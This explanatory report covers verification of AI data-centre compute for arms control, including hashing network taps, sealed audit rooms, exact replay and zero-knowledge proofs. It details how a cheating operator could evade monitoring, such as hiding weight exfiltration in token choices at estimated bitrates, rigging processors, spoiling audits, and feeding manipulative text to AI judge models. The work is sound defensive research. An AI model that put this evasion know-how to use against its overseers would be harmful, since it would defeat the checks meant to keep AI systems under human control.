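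*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) specifies a "Secure Gateway Device" for data centres with 100,000 or more AI chips. The gateway sits just inside the point where the data centre removes the encryption used on outside networks, so it normally handles readable data. A network tap copies the traffic, and the verifier's processor hashes the copy. Only the hashes go to the verifier.

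Each hash is a commitment, like the hash of Princeton's punched card. The prover keeps the original data. If the verifier later asks about a hash, the prover must produce data that give the same hash, so it cannot substitute more innocent-looking data.

Storing all the data is affordable on the links that leave a data centre, but not on the fast links between its AI chips or servers. Baker and colleagues estimate that a single tap on those fast links could fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds. The outside links mostly carry text, which AI models produce as tokens (words or pieces of words). In the worst case that Cankaya and colleagues consider, 100,000 GPUs each produce 2,000 tokens a second, and every token leaves in its own packet of about 200 bytes. A year of this traffic comes to 1,260 petabytes. The drives to store it would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost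 of such a data centre.

Hashing every packet separately would be a mistake, because a hash hides its input only if nobody can guess that input. A model chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 200,000. If a packet carried one token and the rest of it were predictable, the verifier could compute every possible hash in advance and look up the token behind each one. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could guess about seven tokens of ordinary text in a month. They suggest putting at least ten tokens in each packet, or hashing 100 packets together.

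The gateway also has to stop the prover from hiding messages in the timing of packets or in their administrative fields, which the sender can partly choose. It overwrites those fields and releases packets on a fixed schedule. Some fields need unpredictable values for ordinary network security, but a party that chose the values could use them to send a message. Each party's device therefore generates a number and commits to it before seeing the other's. The gateway combines the two bit by bit, writing 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. If the prover's number is 1011 and the verifier's is 0110, the result is 1101. As long as one party chose at random, the other cannot control the result.

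### The parts that both sides inspect

The simple parts that Cankaya wants both sides to inspect are of three kinds.

A passive fibre splitter divides the light in one optical fibre between two. The simplest type is two fibres whose glass cores have been melted together, and an inspector can examine it with a microscope. Cankaya wants inspectors to be able to remove splitters at any time and send them to a laboratory. This would be much easier than removing part of a warhead checker, because a splitter stores none of the data that passes through it.

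The optical link carries data in only one direction. An optical isolator blocks light coming back. As a second safeguard, the sender has a laser but no light detector, and the receiver has a detector but no laser. The prover can also place splitters at both ends and watch for any signal going the wrong way. The AMS/IB of 2000 had a one-way barrier between its fifth computer and its display for the same reason.

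The enclosure has to block every other path out. In a warhead checker it was a steel can, but here it is a room or an entire building. Cankaya notes that secure rooms have established standards, but less is known about defences that could be added to large numbers of existing data centres. The verifier would install sensors for unusual radio signals and sound that would send only an alarm. Cankaya and colleagues also mention power lines and heat as possible paths. The enclosure is the hardest of the three parts to inspect, and the hashes prove little if it has a gap.

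### Why the prover re-sends the hashes

The hash processor serves the verifier but reads the prover's data, so the prover needs to know that it sends only hashes. A splitter on the processor's output gives the prover a copy of every bit sent. The prover hashes its own record of the traffic and compares the results with that copy. If the processor sent a piece of the data in place of a hash, the two would not match.

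A rigged processor could still hide a message in the light itself, for instance in slight changes of timing or wavelength. To remove any such message, the prover passes the hashes through its own equipment, which converts the light into an electrical signal, reads the bits and resends the same bits with a new laser at times the prover has set.

The prover could change a hash on the way. To detect this, a second splitter, placed after the prover's equipment, returns a copy of the new signal to the verifier's hash processor, which compares it with what it sent.

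Comparing hashes detects a leak but does not necessarily prevent one. A rigged processor could send 32 bytes of secret data in place of one hash before the prover noticed. The template in Princeton's warhead checker took up only 36 bytes, so one false hash could leak most of it. A large AI model can take up a terabyte, and leaking all of it would take more than 30 billion false hashes. The prover would still have to protect short secrets such as encryption keys. Since the verifier does not need the hashes immediately, the prover could hold back each one until its own calculation agreed. A deliberate failure would then reveal only that a failure had occurred, and Cankaya proposes an agreed limit on how often that may happen.

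### One block of data from the server to the verifier

Suppose a model writes two answers, the first 120 tokens long and the second 70. Each token leaves in its own packet, and the parties have agreed to hash 150 packets at a time.

1. The AI servers send the packets towards the outside network through the gateway.
2. The gateway overwrites the free header fields and releases the packets on schedule.
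3. The verifier's processor hashes the contents of the first 150 packets, about 30,000 bytes, into a single 32-byte hash.
4. A splitter gives the prover a copy of the hash, which the prover compares with its own calculation.
5. The prover's equipment re-sends the hash, and another splitter returns a copy to the verifier's processor for comparison.
6. The verifier and the prover each record the hash and the time it arrived. The gateway does not add a time of its own, because the last digits of a timestamp could hide a message.
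7. The prover stores the 150 packets and notes that they contain the whole first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second.

If the verifier later picks this hash for checking, the prover takes the stored packets to a secure facility, where computers repeat the work that supposedly produced them.

| Part | Who has to trust it | What protects the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Hash processor | Verifier | The prover recomputes the hashes |
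| Re-sending equipment | Prover | The verifier compares the hashes before and after |
| Random-number devices | Each party trusts its own | Neither party controls the combined number |
| Processor that overwrites headers | Neither party alone | Both check its output against the agreed values |
| Splitters, one-way links and enclosure | Both | Both inspect them |

In Sandia's reprogrammable barrier, the inspector's firmware runs on the host's hardware, so a rigged chip can change the answer. The gateway's hash processor can instead belong entirely to the verifier, because the prover already has the input and can recalculate the output. With a warhead checker, the host could also recalculate the output, but the inspector could not, because the input is secret from the inspector. In the data centre, the verifier only needs its own processor to have received the real traffic at this stage, and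 does not need to repeat the prover's calculation.

### How simple the tap really is

The splitter is simple, but reading the light requires complex equipment. Fast optical links send several brightness levels in quick succession, and the fibre and electronics blur them, so a receiver needs a digital signal processor to recover the bits.

In Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, the figures for a 400-gigabit link show how much depends on this processor. A splitter that takes a fraction f of the light weakens the copy by

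loss = −10 log₁₀ f

decibels, or 10 decibels if f is 0.1. The copy then arrives at between −10 and −7 dBm, a scale on which 0 dBm is one milliwatt. A receiver with a standard light detector and signal processing can read signals at this speed down to −9.7 dBm, so it would usually work. Without signal processing, the limit is about −6 dBm and the copy is too weak. Commercial receivers with a more sensitive detector, the avalanche photodiode, reach −12.1 dBm. At twice the signalling rate, the best standard detector that Cankaya found needs −4.8 dBm even with signal processing, so the copy would probably need amplification.

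The gateway can avoid the weak copy by receiving the full signal and sending it on, but it still needs a signal processor to read the signal. Both parties need fast receivers of their own if they want to check how the gateway overwrites the headers. Much simpler receivers could read the hashes, because a gateway that handles 200 million packets a second and hashes them 100 at a time produces only about 0.5 gigabits of hashes a second.

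Cankaya objects that such processors take years to secure, but the verifier would also need trustworthy processors for its taps, so the objection counts against Cankaya's own timetable of weeks or months. As a partial solution, Cankaya proposes using several devices from different suppliers in each tap and comparing their results. An attacker would then have to compromise all of them in the same way.

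The hashing circuit is complicated for equipment meant to be minimal. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that hashing about 410 gigabits a second would take roughly 66,000 lookup tables, the basic logic elements of an FPGA. If each table holds 64 bits, as is usual in this kind of chip, together they contain about 4.2 million bits of configuration, compared with about 32,000 bits in the entire program of Princeton's warhead checker. A reviewer would have less to read than that, because the circuit consists of twelve identical hashing cores. These figures exclude the header-cleaning logic, which has to keep track of every open connection.

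Cankaya's design is therefore minimal only compared with a GPU. Its more important advantage is that neither party has to convince the other that these chips are trustworthy.

### Taps inside the data centre

A tap on the outside links cannot detect a secret job whose results stay in the building. Taps on the internal networks could provide further evidence, but they cost more.

| Network | What it carries | Estimated cost of taps, as a share of the data centre |
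|---|---|---|
| Outside links | Requests, answers and administration | About 0.01% or less |
| Storage network | Training data and saved models | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| Optical links between AI chips | Intermediate results | 0.2% to 1.5% |

These are Cankaya's estimates. The figure for outside links allows for 100 times as much traffic as the model's answers would produce. It assumes about 150 FPGAs and 300 optical transmitter-receivers, costing $885,000, for a data centre worth $9.3 billion. The estimates for internal links assume that the verifier records only a random sample of the traffic between AI chips.

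Many of the fastest internal links are copper cables, which a passive splitter cannot tap. An active device would have to read the electrical signal and send it on. Cankaya expects this to be expensive, to require help from chip or network vendors, and to take at least a year before manufacturing could begin. Google's largest groups of AI chips contain more than 9,000 chips, so a major training run could take place entirely inside one group, without its data passing through any tap placed between groups.

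### Information that the verifier cannot explain

Even with a perfect record of the outside links, a prover could hide the results of a secret job in the small choices a model makes between words. If the verifier repeats the calculation and gets exactly the same text, there is no room for a hidden message. But rounding differences can make two honest runs produce different text, which gives the prover an excuse for some deviations.

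Using results from Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token would remain unexplained. For 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens a second each, that amounts to

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second.

At this rate, the prover could send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The estimate assumes that the data centre runs at full capacity and that the prover controls all its output. Cankaya's earlier research note put the hidden capacity of the outside links at roughly 100 bits per second, and sending the same model at that rate would take about 2,500 years. The difference probably depends mostly on whether the verifier can reproduce the text exactly. Neither estimate is based on measurements of a real data centre.

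A second design from 2026 focuses on controlling this remainder. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes that all traffic pass through a "verifier interlock", which records commitments to the encrypted traffic. The verifier then picks outputs at random, and the prover must show that a permitted calculation on the recorded inputs predicts them well.

Information theory offers a way to measure the remainder. If the permitted calculation gives the observed token a probability p, the unexplained information is

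u = −log₂ p

bits. A token with a probability of 0.5 leaves one bit unexplained, and a token with a probability of 0.99 leaves about 0.0145 bits. If every token had a probability of 0.99, the 200,000 GPUs in the earlier example could still hide about 5.8 million bits per second. The predictions therefore have to be extremely good before the limit becomes useful for a large data centre.

The interlock and the gateway share most of their principles, including isolating the AI chips, recording commitments and avoiding mutually trusted processors. The interlock handles only encrypted data, so a rigged one could reveal less. The gateway usually reads the text, but it can also hash encrypted traffic if the prover keeps the keys. The interlock proposal does not require an exact match, so it tolerates rounding differences better, but the verifier has to accept a known rate of possible leakage.

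Reproducing outputs exactly would help both designs. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports predicting the exact outputs of four NVIDIA GPU models when the operator discloses the relevant hardware and software settings.

A secret job might produce only a short answer, such as which of two options to choose, and no bandwidth limit would reliably keep that inside the data centre. Cankaya and colleagues think trying to block every bit is probably futile. They also place no limit on hidden information entering the data centre. The gateway is therefore better at keeping a secretly trained model inside than at preventing its owner from using it there.

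### What engineers have built

*Network Traffic Hashing*, by the hardware firm Amodo Design, describes tests of whether ordinary equipment can hash traffic quickly enough. The firm used a 400-gigabit link, a server with a 32-core AMD processor, and a second machine to generate traffic. It compared the BLAKE3, SipHash and AES-GMAC families of functions. Anyone can calculate BLAKE3, but the other two require a secret key.

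| Packet size | Which functions kept up with the incoming traffic |
|---|---|
| 64 bytes | None, although the generator could not fill the link |
| 512 bytes | None |
| 1,500 bytes | SipHash and AES-GMAC |
| 4,096 bytes | SipHash and AES-GMAC |
| 9,000 bytes | All three |

Amodo Design also tried a BlueField-3, an NVIDIA network card with its own processors. Its encryption hardware levelled off at about 162 gigabits a second because every packet had to cross the card's memory twice. Amodo concluded that putting a server on every link would probably be unacceptable where inspectors had to monitor more than 10,000 links, and that some verification plans will probably need FPGAs or custom chips. It has not yet tested an FPGA version. These experiments measured hashing and did not include an optical splitter.

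Packets containing one token each would be about 200 bytes long, in the range where the server performed poorly. This matters less at the edge of a data centre, where Cankaya expects a group of 256 GPUs to send less than one gigabit a second.

The choice of function is a bigger obstacle. SipHash and AES-GMAC performed best, but the prover cannot recompute their results without the verifier's key. If the verifier shares the key, the commitment becomes unreliable, because both functions are designed to resist only attackers who do not know it. With the key to AES-GMAC, a prover could construct different data that gives the same result. Of the three, only BLAKE3 suits the gateway's cross-check, and it kept up only with the largest packets. Hashing many packets together should help, since BLAKE3 is much faster on long inputs.

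The length of the hash also matters. The expected number of hashes before two different inputs produce the same one by accident is

k = √(πN/2),

where N is the number of possible hashes. A full 400-gigabit link can carry about 595 million of the smallest packets a second. With 64-bit hashes, the first accidental match would come after about nine seconds, and with 128-bit hashes after about 1,200 years. A deliberate search could be much faster. At the 200 trillion hashes a second that Cankaya and colleagues assume for a specialised chip, finding two inputs with the same 128-bit hash would take little more than a day. The 256-bit hashes in their design put such a search out of reach.

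Most of the complete system exists only as a specification.

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Passive fibre splitters | Commercial products |
| FPGA-based taps | In commercial use, including 60 devices at the German stock exchange |
| Hashing at 400 gigabits a second | Tested by Amodo on a server, for larger packets |
| Overwriting headers at 100 gigabits a second | Built by university researchers on a programmable switch |
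| The same function wired into an FPGA | Not built |
| Complete gateway with cross-checks | Specified, with a software simulation at 39 megabits a second |
| Verifier interlock | Specified, with an outline plan for a prototype |

The stock exchange is a useful precedent for speed and reliability but a weaker one for trust, because it chose its own equipment and did not have to let traders check it. *Fides*, an open-source software testbed for a packet-hashing tap, reports that Amodo rated only four of 17 necessary engineering projects as active.

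### Installation, power and alarms

Cankaya lists secure installation, power supply and alarms as open problems. Installation is difficult because inspectors must find every cable leaving the enclosure and confirm that it passes through a tap. They must then watch the cabling continuously, since one unrecorded fibre would defeat the system.

The prover normally controls the building's electricity, so it could cut power to a tap and call this an accident. A battery supplied by the verifier would help, but the prover would have to check that nothing else was inside it. The prover also has a legitimate interest in keeping its service running. Cankaya estimates that a group of 256 GPUs could earn $100,000 a day, all of which depends on the outside link. If the gateway broke, an operator would want to bypass it, but the verifier cannot allow that.

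If the verifier's processor detects that the prover changed a hash, it may have difficulty raising an alarm, because it is inside the prover's building and its only connection runs through the prover's equipment. The processor could sign and number the hashes so that the verifier outside would notice a missing or altered one. But the prover cannot recalculate a signature without the secret key, so a rigged processor might hide data in it. To prevent this, the parties would need a type of signature with only one valid result for each message. A missing hash would also not show who was at fault, so the parties would have to agree in advance how to investigate.

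### Data centres without taps

A state could comply at every declared data centre and train a forbidden model somewhere else. No tap would record that training, because inspectors can install taps only in buildings they know about. Warhead checkers had the same limitation, since they could confirm a declared warhead but could not find one hidden in an undeclared store.

Cankaya and colleagues treat undeclared computing resources as a separate problem, outside the gateway's scope. This is reasonable, but finding and tracking the chips has to come first. If a country had a million advanced AI chips and inspectors could not account for 10% of them, the missing 100,000 could fill a data centre of the size the gateway is meant to monitor. Cankaya argues in a research note that large concentrations of AI chips are difficult to conceal. That helps against one enormous hidden site, but less if a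 state can spread its chips over many small sites and still do something useful with them. How complete the chip count has to be depends on how much secret computing would matter, which Cankaya has asked other researchers to study.

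## Checking the evidence inside a shared facility

A verifier that has tapped every declared data centre has a long list of hashes but can't tell from them what the computers did. Cankaya gives examples of rules a treaty might contain, such as a list of approved AI models and a ban on using them for fraud or covert influence campaigns. To enforce such rules, somebody has to open a sample of the records, repeat the calculations that supposedly produced them, and judge whether the results broke a rule.

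A minimal device cannot check the evidence. Repeating a large model's work takes a lot of computing power, and the parties must be able to replace the software that judges the results, because the rules will change and provers will look for new ways to disguise cheating. Cankaya sees an advantage in replaceable software because the verifier can recheck old records with newer programs, so a cheating prover has to fool software that nobody has written yet. But the records contain the prover's models and its customers' data, so they cannot go to the verifier's own laboratory.

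### Three computers in a sealed room

Cankaya's solution is a small audit facility inside the prover's data centre, perhaps no larger than three server racks and cut off from every network. It contains at least three computing systems with different suppliers, hardware and software. The prover trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. An audit has seven steps:

1. The verifier chooses some hashes and sends them in through a one-way optical link.
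2. The prover enters the data behind those hashes, along with the model and the settings it used.
3. Optical splitters give all three systems identical copies.
4. Each system checks that the data match the hashes and reassembles the packets into files.
5. Each system repeats the calculation and compares the result with the record.
6. Each system checks the content against the treaty's rules.
7. The systems compare their verdicts. If they agree, the verdict goes to both parties. If they disagree, nothing leaves the room and the parties investigate.

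The verdict contains very little information. It might list only the hashes that the systems checked if the audit was clean, or identify the hashes of the suspicious data if there was a violation.

Cankaya cites the warhead checkers CIVET and TRIS as precedents, but each was a single device that both sides had to trust. Here each party can rely on its own system. Both systems must endorse a message before it leaves the room, so the verifier's system can block a false "compliant" result and the prover's can block a message containing stolen data.

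The same rule gives each party a veto. A prover that is about to fail an audit can make its own system disagree, which turns clear evidence of a violation into an unexplained fault. Cankaya's draft does not cover how to investigate such disagreements, which is partly a political question. The device that enters the data is an open problem, and so is the facility's power supply, as it is for the taps.

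### The instructor and the executor

Each system has to run AI models, which requires chips that even their owner cannot fully check. Cankaya therefore splits each system in two. The owner has to trust only the "instructor", a small machine built for security, possibly from an FPGA. The "executor" is a fast commercial AI server.

Suppose the prover claims that a model produced a certain list of internal values from a certain text. The instructor sends the model and the text to the executor but withholds the claimed list. The executor does the calculation and returns its own list, and the instructor compares the two. A rigged executor that had the claimed list could return a copy of it, but without the list it has to do the calculation correctly to pass.

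This protection has a gap because the prover supplies the inputs and could hide the expected answer in an unused field for a rigged executor to read. To prevent this, the instructor would have to remove everything from the inputs that the calculation does not need.

Withholding the answer also helps much less when the executor has to judge whether a text broke a rule, because there are only two possible verdicts and a rigged executor can always return "compliant". The verifier's instructor could catch this by mixing in texts it knows to be violations, as long as the executor cannot recognise them as tests.

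### A small checker for a complex processor

The closest working precedent is TrustGuard, a Princeton University design that places a small checker, the Sentry, between an untrusted processor and its connections to the outside. *Architectural Support for Containment-based Security* (Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) explains that the processor runs an approved program and sends the Sentry the result of each instruction. The Sentry repeats the arithmetic and uses cryptographic codes to check that nobody has altered the data in memory. It holds back each output until it has checked every step that output depends on.

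Checking a calculation can be simpler than performing it. If a program multiplies 3 by 4 and then adds 5, the processor must finish the multiplication before starting the addition. The Sentry receives both results, 12 and 17, and can check 3 × 4 = 12 and 12 + 5 = 17 at the same time. It can therefore keep up at half the processor's clock speed and without most of the circuitry that makes modern processors fast.

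The Sentry took 3,543 lines of hardware description code. Leon3, a simple processor from the family that White recommended for arms control in 2001, took 7,270, and three other, more complex processors took between 15,450 and 22,827. The designs are written in different languages, so these counts are only a rough guide to complexity.

Zhang and colleagues simulated the complete system, including attacks on it, and found that the Sentry slowed the processor by about 15% on average. They built only the Sentry, on an FPGA. The simulation used ARM instructions and the prototype used RISC-V, so the slowdown and the line count come from different versions of the design.

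TrustGuard is good evidence that a small device can control what a complicated one sends out. It is weaker evidence for an AI audit, because it covers a single-core processor, whereas a GPU does thousands of operations at once. The instructor avoids this difficulty by comparing only final results. Zhang and colleagues also exclude leaks through timing, energy use and deliberate failures, which would all matter in a facility holding secret models. The Sentry confirms only that an approved program ran correctly, so somebody still has to review the program.

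### How many records to check

The audit facility can be small because the verifier needs to check only a sample. If a fraction p of the records contains violations, one random check misses them with probability 1 − p. All of n independent checks miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one violation is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

To find what a clean audit rules out with 95% confidence, set P to 0.95 and solve for p:

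p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The formula does not need the total number of records, as long as that total is much larger than the sample. The last column of the table applies each limit to Cankaya's example, a company with 200,000 GPUs that answers about 17 billion requests a day.

| Clean checks | Upper limit on violations, 95% confidence | Requests a day at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.99% | 169 million |
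| 1,000 | 0.30% | 51 million |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 17 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 5 million |

An audit of 10,000 requests can therefore find no violations even if about five million occur each day. Repeating the audit helps catch a prover that keeps cheating. If 0.01% of requests break the rules, 10,000 daily checks have a 63% chance of finding a violation on the first day and a 95% chance within three days. But they would almost certainly miss a single dangerous request among 17 billion. Sampling suits rules that a prover has to break many times to gain anything.

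The formula also assumes that the records are complete, so it does not cover work in an undeclared data centre or results sent out through an unmonitored cable. Cankaya suggests an optional second source of evidence: the verifier requests random pieces of the data that a machine should have in memory and times the reply. Filling the memory with random data before this check would show that no room remained for a hidden model.

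The verifier must also choose records at random. The prover may label its records to help the verifier find complete files, but if the verifier uses those labels to decide what to check, the prover can steer it away from violations.

Finally, the test has to recognise every violation in the records it checks. If it recognises only half of them, the limit after 10,000 clean checks doubles to 0.06%. If the prover has a disguise that always works, more checks won't help. The test also has to avoid false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one honest record in a thousand, it would raise about ten false alarms in every 10,000 checks, and a cheating prover could dismiss a real alarm as another false one.

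### Repeating a calculation exactly

The rounding differences that leave room for hidden messages also make replay less useful. Computers round after every addition, so the order of addition matters. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because rounding removes each 4, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. A GPU divides long sums among many circuits, and the order can change with the hardware, the software and the number of requests it processes together.

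*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, also by Cankaya, reports that unmodified programs usually gave identical results when run with the same GPU model, exact weights (the numbers a model learns in training), software versions, division of the model among GPUs, and batch size (the number of requests processed together). The prover would have to record all of these. Only the batch size changes during normal operation, so recording it adds one whole number per step. The exceptions were some programs for compressed weights, in which parts of the GPU add to a shared total in whatever order they finish.

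Cankaya also wrote an emulator that runs on ordinary processors and predicts how a GPU will round. In tests on Qwen3-4B, a small language model, the emulator exactly matched four GPU models in one of the two main types of calculation. In the other, attention, it matched all 71 million intermediate values at a length of 4,000 tokens. Different computers in the audit facility could therefore produce identical results.

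The emulator does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. Most leading models are of this type. Repeated runs of several such models on the same type of GPU matched, so an executor with that type of GPU could replay them. Training is harder because more of its programs add numbers in an unpredictable order. The paper includes no tests of training.

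The paper estimates the computing power needed to replay 3,200 sequences a day, each 6,000 tokens long, from a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. The raw arithmetic would occupy about three large server processors, and emulating the rounding would multiply that by at least ten. The paper's upper estimate, for 32,000 daily sequences of 100,000 tokens each, is 275 processors before emulating the rounding. That figure seems to omit the paper's assumption that processors reach only 60% of their top speed. Including it would raise the figure to about 460.

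A more important weakness is that the sampling calculation treats the 3,200 sequences as independent, although they come from 50 batches of 64. If 0.1% of sequences break the rules and the violations are spread evenly, the chance of finding one is 96%. If the prover concentrates them in whole batches, the verifier has in effect made only 50 checks, and the chance falls to about 5%. The verifier can avoid this by choosing one sequence from each of 3,200 batches. That should take no more work, because the contents of the other requests in a batch did not affect the results in the tests.

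Exact replay also lets the verifier detect some undeclared work, because an extra request in a batch can change the rounding in the others. But some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical results, and batch size made no difference when the models were reading prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens.

### Proofs in place of a sealed room

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for the audit facility. The prover would run the calculation on its own computers and send the verifier a mathematical proof that a committed model had produced the committed output. The verifier would learn only that the claim was true, as in the warhead measurements based on the same idea. Cankaya treats this as a second plan, for use if the computation needed for the proofs falls far enough.

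The computation needed for these proofs has fallen quickly on specialised systems, but general tools remain slow. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that 32 processor threads took 104 seconds to prove 16 tokens from GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by current standards. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a much faster prover for ordinary GPUs and compares it with FlashProve, a system from the AI company Anthropic.

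| System | Model | Time on one GPU | Hides the model's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | Yes |
| Sable, 2026 | 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve, 2026 | 401 billion parameters, 16 billion used per token | About 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | Yes |

At Sable's speed, 11 GPUs could produce 10,000 proofs a day, which would cost $640 at the reported 6.4 cents each. Proving still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. The larger problem is secrecy, because each proof reveals a little about the calculation. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model's weights, and an audit at this rate would produce that many in two days.

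FlashProve hides the weights, and at the speed in the table a single GPU could cover more than 9,000 samples a day. But by default, each proof checks only one token, the most likely one to follow the 1,024 tokens before it. An optional setting checks every token of a stored answer against a looser standard. FlashProve's commitment to the weights supports at most 688,127 batches. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) removes this limit by masking the values with new random numbers in every proof, but requires storing about 32 bytes per parameter, or about 13 terabytes for a model with 401 billion parameters.

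Sable and FlashProve both produce proofs about a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Sable's version had the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. A proof about this version would not explain the original's recorded output, so the prover would have to serve the whole-number version to its customers. Cankaya considers reproducing a GPU's rounding inside a proof an open problem. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) also replaces the rounding with whole-number arithmetic, which gives the same bits on different hardware. If AI companies adopted such arithmetic for normal use, both replay and proofs would become easier.

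Methods that need less computation tend to reveal more information. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) takes 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a calculation, while zkLLM takes 388 seconds to prove one on the same seven-billion-parameter model. But the first method's proofs contain some of the model's weights, which a state guarding its models could not accept.

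Proofs of training are less advanced. The earlier system Kaizen needed 882 seconds to prove each training step of a small image-recognition network, so 100,000 steps would take almost three years. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports certifying a much larger model in less time than earlier systems needed for one step. It certifies the outcome of training, and its benchmarks used synthetic numbers.

A proof that a model produced an answer also does not show that the answer was allowed. To keep the answer secret, the prover would have to run the compliance test inside the proof as well, which would take a lot of computation if the test used a large AI model.

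### A much larger information barrier

Cankaya's facility does the same job as a warhead checker, but the secrets and the machinery are far larger.

| | Princeton's Apple IIe device | Audit facility |
|---|---|---|
| Secret inside | Twelve numbers, 36 bytes | AI models of up to a terabyte or more, and customers' data |
| Program | About 4,000 bytes, fixed | Replaceable, and may include AI models |
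| Hardware | One 8-bit computer | Three clusters with AI chips |
| Output | Pass or fail | Verdict and a few hashes |

Each new program could introduce a leak or a hidden switch. The instructor can refuse any program not signed by both parties, but the protection this gives depends on how well they reviewed the program before signing.

The rule against releasing a disputed verdict also creates a leak. The verifier's system could deliberately output a different verdict whenever a certain bit of a secret was 1, and the verifier outside could infer that bit from the missing verdict. Cankaya counts this as one bit leaked per fault and would limit the number of such faults, as at the gateway.

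That count is too low if the verifier can see which audit failed. With 10,000 audits in a day, choosing which one to spoil can convey log₂ 10,000, or about 13 bits. Twelve faults can convey about 130 bits, enough for a typical encryption key. The facility could instead release one combined verdict a day, so a fault would reveal only that something went wrong that day. But then one accidental fault would hold up all 10,000 results.

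### Facilities that both sides verify

Harack and colleagues propose installing narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres and sending the complex work to a "mutually verified data center", which would run computations without exposing private data. Both states would have to trust the same facility, whereas Cankaya's approach lets each state trust its own computers. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot verify compliance with rules about data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort.

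That forecast depends on finding a way to prove that two advanced chips are identical. A purpose-built facility makes the problem smaller. It needs far fewer chips than the data centres it checks, and because audits can run slowly, the states could choose older, simpler chips. They could also guard one site more closely than hundreds. But the prover would have to send its secrets there. Cankaya leaves open whether to build an audit room in every data centre or a few shared ones.

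*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a compromise that uses computers from only one side. The prover could repeat the calculation inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, or the verifier could repeat it inside an enclosure that the prover controls. The paper's third option is a zero-knowledge proof.

### When the computers share a flaw

With three systems in the room, neither side has to inspect the other's chips. The protection added by the third system depends on how different the systems are. The prover's own system will help it cheat, so the prover has to defeat the other two. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose each of those two has an independent 1% chance of containing a flaw the prover can use. The prover then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. If there is also a 0.5% chance that both contain the same flaw, success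 becomes about 50 times as likely.

Chips from different suppliers can share a flaw because their designers may license the same blocks of circuitry. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that lists malicious licensed blocks among the threats to chips and finds that no single technique is enough against a highly capable attacker.

Requiring identical results also makes it harder to keep the three systems diverse. All three have to reproduce a GPU's rounding to the last bit, so their engineers will probably use the same measurements, and perhaps the same emulator. The conflict is worse if AI models judge the content. Three different models would give different results in borderline cases, and every mismatch would block a verdict. If all three systems ran the same model, a text written to manipulate one would manipulate them all. The prover supplies the text, so it could carry out this attack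 through the permitted input, just as the radioactive label could trigger a rigged warhead checker.

There is little evidence about how well redundancy works against sabotage. Aircraft, trains and spacecraft compare the outputs of redundant computers, but mainly to catch accidental faults. SAFER PATH, a design intended to withstand sabotaged processors, relies on varied hardware, but Cankaya notes that its prototype used 30 identical processor cores on one FPGA. Zhang and colleagues agree that diverse designs make a backdoor more likely to be detected, but say that their high cost limits them to systems such as military equipment and aircraft. This cost matters less for three server racks than for a whole data centre.

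If each side can secure its own instructor, redundancy can therefore replace inspection of the other side's chips, but not of whatever the three systems have in common, especially the audit program. Both sides could realistically review a program that checks hashes, compares replayed results and looks up a model on an approved list. They have no comparable way to review an AI model that decides what a text is for, so the facility's verdicts on forbidden uses would deserve less confidence than those on which model ran.
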